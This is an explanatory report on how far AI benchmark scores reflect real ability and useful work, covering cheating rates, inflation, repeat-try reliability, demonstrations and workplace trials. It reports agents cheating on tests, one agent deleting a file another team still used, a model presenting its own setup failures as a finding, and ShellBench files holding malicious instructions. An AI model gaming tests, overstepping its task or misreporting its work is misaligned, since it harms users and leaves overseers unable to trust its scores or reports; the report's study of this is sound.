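The security firm Gray Swan published the widest comparison in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists rates for models that are missing from the tracker's front page:

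| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. These estimates are rough, with a plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore unreliable, but an error of that size could not put Gemini 3.8 Flash near the top. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

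How much cheating raises a benchmark score depends on how often the model cheats on tasks it could not have solved and how often that cheating succeeds. A model that honestly solves 30% of the tasks and successfully cheats on half of the rest scores 65%. Gray Swan's cheating rate can't be converted directly into benchmark points, because it counts any improper shortcut, including some that would not raise a score on an ordinary benchmark. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

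Measuring how much cheating raises scores requires reading the record of each run. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did this for 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, of which only 26.1 points came from tasks solved without cheating. The proportion will differ on other benchmarks, because answers to public security puzzles are often easy to find online. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, and Google reported a DeepSWE score of 73.7% for it, six points above Claude Fable 5.1. Its high cheating rate is a good reason to read the DeepSWE runs before believing that score, though it doesn't show that the model cheated on them.

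### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test with no leaks, faults or cheating can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. On a software engineering benchmark that checks only whether a change passes some tests, a model can score well with code that no maintainer would accept. The score correctly measures the model's ability to pass those tests, which is narrower than the ability to do software engineering.

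*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. A score of 80% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, if the problems are treated as a sample of all similar ones. The scores of leading models have often differed by less than that.

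Epoch AI now reviews and grades individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that, of the eight it reviewed for its October 2026 update, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The other four had not published enough information for Epoch AI to decide, so their users have to take their validity on trust. Eight benchmarks are a small sample, and Epoch AI may have picked ones it had doubts about.

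According to Hong and colleagues, even careful designers end up with narrow tests because benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check a number or run some code, but judging whether a report is persuasive or an experiment is worth doing takes an expert's time. Designers also tend to set the difficulty so that the test separates new models from old ones, so a reader learns little about how either compares with a person.

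### Jobs without a benchmark

In October 2026, Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, published *A benchmark map of the US economy*, an attempt to measure how much of the economy AI benchmarks cover. It matches the prompts in 29 benchmarks to O*NET, a US government database that divides 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) and 924 tasks (5%).

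| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. The covered occupations have on average only between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation in the database has about twenty.

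Mercor earns money by filling such gaps, and its rules make the gap look wide. It counts only public benchmarks for agents on which models have not yet reached the ceiling, which excludes private tests and older exams in law or medicine. Many of the uncovered occupations are also largely physical, so nobody would expect scores on computer tasks to apply to them. But *AI Agents for Human Work*, a research project with no connection to Mercor, also found that benchmarks for agents focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

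Even if every score is correct, low coverage becomes a problem when someone takes a high average as a measure of office work in general. If designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, then models probably do worse on the untested tasks.

### How much of the progress is inflation

People who trust the overall trend accept most of these criticisms but reply that inflated scores explain only part of the trend. If leaked test questions add 10 points to every model's score, the differences between models stay the same. Inflation creates a false upward trend only if it grows from one model to the next.

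Training on the test task has made progress look larger than it was. Most of the apparent progress that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined disappeared once every model had the same training for the task. Score inflation can also shrink over time, which hides progress. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's scenarios. On a benchmark where cheating raises scores, the older model's score would be more inflated, so the gap between the two scores would understate the newer model's improvement.

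Broken problems cannot explain all of the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores. The best early score, 23.3%, means the model passed 170 problems. Even if all 170 were sound, that is 35% of the 482 sound problems. The later score means 587 passed. Even if these included all 249 broken problems, the other 338 are 70% of the sound ones. Under these assumptions, which are the least favorable to progress, the success rate on sound problems doubled in eight months. This calculation does not account for leaks among the sound problems. OpenAI found fewer leaks in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix, but it could check only the models available in February.

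Newly written tests deal with leaks more directly. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more points on the ExploitBench version made from recent flaws than on the old version. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) gives models' scores on simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark that Mercor had recently written, which show a longer trend. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to 0%, GPT-5 scored about 69%, and Claude Opus 5 scored at or near 100%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out too early to have trained on the benchmark, so leaks can't explain the rise between them. However, the comparison covered only four well-defined tasks, and Mercor has an interest in promoting its benchmark.

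Epoch AI ran a similar check with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game played with cards. The game is nearly ten years old, and models know a lot about it from their training data. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. To see how much of this came from prior knowledge, the researchers also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that, at the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two figures are not directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but both can be roughly compared with the win rates of top human players, which are about 85% in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra won a fifth as often as those players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, which it knew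 less about.

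## What a demonstration shows and what an average score shows

GPT-6 Astra can beat Slay the Spire at its hardest setting, but it loses about five games in six. People who say a model "can do" something may mean that it has succeeded at least once under good conditions, or that it succeeds so reliably that nobody needs to check. A demonstration is usually evidence for the weaker claim, but readers often take it as support for the stronger one.

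### One success and many successes

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k attempts = p^k

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.7, then over k = 5 attempts it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once and a 17% chance of succeeding every time. Someone who shows the model doing the task and a user who complains that it failed at least once this week can therefore both be right.

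Whether a model's best attempt or its average score matters more depends on how easily someone can check the results. A programmer with good automatic tests can run five attempts and keep one that passes. A company whose model sends invoices to customers can't take back the wrong ones, so the average score matters more to it.

Real attempts are not independent, because whatever makes a question hard for a model is still there the next time it tries. Here are three imaginary models that all have an average score of 70%:

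| Where the model succeeds | At least once in five tries | All five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every task | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always on 40% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 98% | 42% |
| Always on 70% of tasks, never on the rest | 70% | 70% |

Retries fix nearly all of the first model's failures, but nobody could leave it unsupervised on any task. The last model fails the same tasks on every retry, but a user who learns which tasks it handles can rely on it for those. Testers can't tell the two models apart by their average score, so they have to run each task several times.

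### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions meant to be easy for people. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, 58% of which include a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

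The researchers used the six answers to each question to calculate how a model would do in four tries. If a model gets five of the six right, any four of its answers include at least one right one, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four are entirely right. The model therefore scores 100% for succeeding at least once and 33% for succeeding every time. For a group of four questions, the researchers multiplied the four "every time" scores to get the chance of sixteen right answers in a row. A model that is perfect on three questions and gets five out of six on the fourth scores 33% for the whole group.

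| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
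| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% in the last column. Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling (succeeding at least once) from its floor (succeeding consistently), and argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only the ceiling. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on sixteen. Refusals explain part of that 29.4-point gap. Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of tries, which alone lowered its score in the last column by 4.4 points.

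A model can have a low floor even if it behaves consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% falls only to 97.5% over four tries, whereas it would fall to 91.5% if the tries were independent. Astra therefore gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. About eleven questions that it practically never solves, spread over ten or so groups, would explain almost all of its shortfall in the last column. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

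The headline ceiling is also very easy to reach. Kelly and colleagues count a group of four questions as solved if any of sixteen tries across the group succeeds, so a model that can't answer three of the questions still gets full credit. By that measure, nearly every model scores close to 100%. The share of single questions solved at least once in four tries is a better guide to what the models can do.

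Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on one try. The researchers didn't ask people to repeat a question or try the variants, so the exam doesn't show that people are more dependable than models. It does suggest that people and models find different things hard. On the original questions, people did best with pictures and worst with mathematics and language, while the models did best at mathematics and worst with pictures.

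Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors, was also one of the tested models, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72%. Extra reasoning barely helped on vision tasks, presumably because it can't recover details that the model missed in the image. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its sixteen-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

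The 86% is lower than models would score on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. With twenty tries in total, even a question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of getting in. Some questions therefore expose real blind spots, while others probably got in because of a single chance mistake. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the models used for filtering came from all three companies in the comparison.

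### Choosing the failures and choosing the successes

The same kind of selection caused a dispute in 2020, when there was much less information about how people had chosen their examples. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests in which GPT-3 had to continue a short story sensibly. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. They judged 71 continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. In one failure, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead."

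Marcus and Davis had first tried their problems on *AI Dungeon*, the game built on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered reasonably. They didn't record how many they discarded, so we can't work out GPT-3's score on the full set from its 45% on the rest. Suppose GPT-3 would also have answered all the discarded problems well. Its score on the full set would then be about 51% if they had discarded one problem in ten, and about 95% if they had discarded nine in ten.

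Marcus and Davis published every prompt and answer, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned others not to use the problems as a benchmark. A few absurd answers are enough to refute a claim that a system reasons dependably about everyday life, however hard someone had to look for them. But *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), their article about the tests, claims in its subtitle that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". A hand-picked set of failures can't support such a broad claim, especially alongside 71 successes.

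Critics also disputed the grading. In another test, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbor to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the story was already strange, so a strange continuation seems fair.

The record also shows that one sample proves little. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and once with some randomness. When told that a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo at the birth, GPT-3 correctly put the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero but wrongly put it in Tokyo with randomness. Randomness gave the better answer on a problem about getting a wide table through a doorway. GPT-3 sensibly proposed taking the table apart, whereas at temperature zero it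 proposed sawing the door in half.

Enthusiasts, by contrast, selected GPT-3's successes. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion from the same period, lists how this happens. Users retry until they get a good answer, cut off the text where it goes wrong, and post only the interesting results. Readers then pass on the best of what they see. If GPT-3 writes a good poem once in fifty attempts and a thousand people try once each, they will get about twenty good poems, and someone who sees only those twenty will think it writes well every time.

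A reply in that discussion argues that bad prompts and settings mislead people about a model's abilities far more than selection does. Selection can make a one-in-a-hundred success look routine, but with a bad setting a model may almost never succeed at a task it could otherwise do easily. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and three wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%, while one wrong answer has a probability of 40%. Temperature zero always picks the most likely token, so the model gives the wrong answer every time, even though 60% of random samples would be right. The reply claims that some of the GPT-3 failures people were sharing arose this way.

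Both complaints are fair, but they affect different claims. By Branwen's principle, a selected success can still prove that a model has an ability, though it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A selected failure proves that the model isn't perfectly dependable, but not that it lacks the ability. Humanity's First Exam supports this last point with much better data. Among the stronger models, failing a question was only weakly related to failing its close variants, so a single failure often comes from a particular picture or wording.

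### How much of the work people did

Even a success on the first attempt may owe a lot to the person who set it up. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reports that from a single prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick of a small USB keyboard and wrote six games for it. When Mollick asked for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed in minutes.

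Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked the model to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas, then read public records from 201 local governments to produce a first issue of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick was impressed by the plan, and the demonstration is good evidence that the model can plan a business. It doesn't show whether the model can run one, because Mollick stopped before the launch.

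The human share is harder to establish in scientific work, as Anthropic found in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA. From these they chose 3,500 systems to examine more closely and wrote reports on 20 of them.

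One of these systems, a new one that Anthropic called ART, is found in viruses that infect bacteria. The DNA beside its enzyme's gene contains a long row of evenly spaced repeats, similar to the row where CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, stores the guides that tell it where to cut. Anthropic's scientists found short RNA copies of the repeats when the virus infected bacteria, so the repeats probably do something, but nobody knows what. Nothing so far shows that ART can edit genes.

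Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's own accounts, which differ on how much people did. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention and ended with written reports for human reviewers. The scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. In its post, the company had said the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

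A prompt can also contain a lot of expertise, since telling agents which enzymes to collect and what counts as unusual already narrows the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different problem. Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for over a year. It had not published the finding, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but suspects the search relied more on human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that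 it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

If the Copenhagen team was first, Anthropic loses its claim to priority, but its agents could still have found the pattern on their own. The match would help confirm that the pattern is real. The result would be weaker evidence of ability only if the prompt or the training data had given the answer away, as with a leaked benchmark question. Repeating the search from the same prompt, with outside biologists watching, would show how often the agents find ART without further help, but it couldn't rule out a hint in the training data.

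Biologists also disagree about what the agents accomplished. The biologist Lucas Harrington objects that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*). The article treats cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few as legitimate scientific work. That seems right, and Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, found the result intriguing enough to merit further study. The agents showed that they can carry out a long search and find something experts want to pursue. To judge how dependably they do it, we would also need to know how many of the other 19 reports were any good.

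### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof in a language such as Lean removes one of these doubts. The checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement means what they intended, they can trust the proof regardless of how it was found. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP would be just as correct if they had taken ten thousand attempts or if a mathematician had supplied the main idea. Biologists have no such program for ART and must find out what it does by experiment.

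How much the proof shows about the model's ability still depends on how many attempts the model made and how much help it had. When a mathematician and a model prove a theorem together, the checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but not who contributed what. People can also disagree about how important a result is and who deserves credit for it. Newsroom America reports that after OpenAI's agents solved a million-dollar mathematics problem in September, *Scientific American* asked whether it was the result that mathematicians care about most. The article did not argue that the solution was wrong. A mathematician separately complained that the models had used earlier work without credit.

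Automatic checking also makes a low success rate much less of a problem. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success takes twenty attempts and $200 on average, and checking adds almost nothing to that. If an expert has to spend an hour reading each attempt instead, most of the cost is the expert's time.

### What a demonstration should report

A demonstration should come with the number of attempts, including failures and attempts stopped early. Even a success on the first try is weak evidence that a model is dependable. For an unbroken run of successes, the table gives the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with that run, defined as the rate at which a model would produce it 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the tasks are drawn at random from the kind in question.

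| Successes without a failure | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Repeating one prompt 299 times doesn't meet that condition, because the model may handle that prompt well and a slightly different one badly. Participants in the 2020 discussion suggested rewording each prompt several times, counting every retry, and showing some of the failures.

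A description of the human help should include the full prompt, every later correction, and any choice people made among the results. Mollick's account of the Auden website gives most of this information in a paragraph. For a long project such as the ART search, the developer could publish the agents' logs and mark where people stepped in.

The cost of a demonstration should include all the attempts, not just the successful one, and the hours people spent preparing the task and checking the results. A demonstration that took a thousand dollars of computing and a week of an expert's time may still be impressive, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user can get the same result for the price of one prompt.

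Finally, readers need to know how the task was chosen, ideally in advance of the model's attempt, and what happened to the tasks left out. Marcus and Davis disclosed their filter but not how many problems it removed, so readers can't interpret their totals. Kelly and colleagues also selected for failures, but they published the count at each stage. They started with 321 original questions and discarded six because they could not write enough variants that made a model fail. They then dropped 64 that too few people solved and 115 with faults such as ambiguous wording, which left the 136 groups in the exam.

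## Whether higher scores mean better work

Researchers can test whether high benchmark scores go with useful work by giving the same models real jobs and judging the results as an employer or client would. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and reported success rates for leading models ranging from zero to 83%. The rates vary partly because the trials differ in how they chose tasks and what they counted as finished.

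### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. The agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes using this method more generally, by picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the trial as models improve.

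Epoch AI ran a larger trial in October. Mantell and Stewart report that six leading models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

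The graders used a rubric listing the requirements that Epoch AI's staff have to meet in the same work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The organization could safely hand a task over only if a model met 100% of the requirements.

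Models that score 65% may have more than a third of the work left, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like that can make a report useless even if it meets most of the rubric. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

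Epoch AI had also removed the task of making a basic chart from the trial, because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it makes the average score a poor measure of progress. If Epoch AI removes every task that models master, the score could stay near 65% even as models do more and more of the work.

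In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bogaart and colleagues had just given Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the leaders in October. The five extra points did not change the verdict, but a pass-or-fail verdict can't show partial improvement. Both rounds also cover the work of only one small research organization.

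### Everyday requests

ShellBench tests more ordinary work. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 tasks that draw on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with AI agents. The typical request is 43 words but comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. Some of the files are out of date, and a few contain malicious instructions. Ninety of the tasks have a rubric, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every required item.

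In *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%, though Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as Astra. Average pass rates varied little across the five harnesses tested, from 42.9% to 45.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a different harness had raised Astra's score by more than 35 points. OpenClaw had the highest average of the five ShellBench harnesses, and its foundation helped build the benchmark, but its lead is too small to matter much.

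The rubrics contain 721 criteria, or about eight per task. An agent that meets each of eight independent criteria 94% of the time will meet all eight 61% of the time, so ShellBench scores could be this low even if agents rarely fail any one criterion.

In a task about planning a group dinner, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts (29%) met every requirement. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 91%. Someone planning a dinner might not care about missing file names, but an accountant checking expenses probably would. Since 77 of the tasks require the agent to name its files, how well the headline score of 62.5% reflects useful work depends a good deal on whether users need those names.

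Other failures would matter to anyone. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task. Of all 53,100 runs, 15.7% broke at least one safety requirement. In about a tenth of the runs that got all the facts right, the agent still did something unsafe. The researchers did not test the AI companies' own consumer apps, so the results may not match what most users see.

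GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% on all three. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, the figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Instead, it failed about a quarter of the tasks on all three tries. Koc adds that some of the variation between tries may come from the judge, which graded each run only once.

Longer projects offer more chances for a single failure to spoil the result. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from multi-week projects, with information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

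### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated videos, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

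Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate when the index launched was also 2.5%, so it rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Better models were only part of the reason, because the testers also improved the set-up for the three newest ones. These models had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the money ran out. The testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other two $50 each, because Fable 5 costs more per token. They did not publish how much of the gain came from these changes.

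OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, gives much more favorable results. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Graders who work in the same field compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

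GPT-5.2 produced work at least as good as a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. A GDPval task comes with the instructions and files it needs and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which models produce well. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require the model to operate design or video software and check the result by eye or ear. Which figure applies to a company depends on the kind of work it does.

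The average also depends on which professions a test includes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks, so a test should focus on fields where better models are worth most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. It is more useful than GDPval for deciding whether to buy an expensive model, but less useful for estimating how much of all office work AI could do.

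### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in time instead of percentages. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first measured or estimated how long each task takes a skilled person. It then had models attempt the tasks and fitted an S-curve to each model's results:

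chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs and b is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In the first results, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. For a model with a horizon of two hours, the curve then gives:

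| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do two hours of work unsupervised. The curve predicts 99% success only for tasks of up to about half a minute, though it is least reliable at such extremes.

METR's estimates rose from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the test, leaving too few hard ones to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Measuring stronger models precisely requires longer tasks, each of which takes skilled people many hours to complete.

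The human times also come mostly from people who were new to the material. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. A task that takes a newcomer 14.5 hours might therefore take an experienced employee between 50 minutes and three hours. METR warns against reading a time horizon as the amount of an expert's work that a model can replace.

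The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This holds fairly well in programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the Remote Labor Index, where models do no worse on longer projects. Current models can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, even when a professional could do it quickly, yet they need only minutes for some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours. A single time horizon would be misleading for work this varied.

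### When people use the models

The trials so far mostly measure what a model does alone. In practice, people work with models, so the share of tasks a model passes alone may not indicate whether it saves them time.

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up the work of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The mistaken estimates still give good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

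METR began a larger round in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically clear, since both intervals included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most on those tasks. In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning the experiment for this reason.

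OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) uses records of real work inside the company. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

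A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly that length. This is shorter than METR's estimate of 14.5 hours for a model from eight months earlier, but the two figures may roughly agree if OpenAI's times are for its own experienced researchers and METR's are for newcomers who need 5 to 18 times as long. The OpenAI figure also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. Researchers may avoid tasks they expect agents to fail, or hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so both the success rate and its rise could be different for randomly chosen tasks.

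The evidence from laboratory biology is less favorable, though it concerns older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by a different Hong and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, one group with AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to be sure of an effect. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit in core-task completion, but it does make a very large one unlikely for models of that period.

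### Why scores and work come apart

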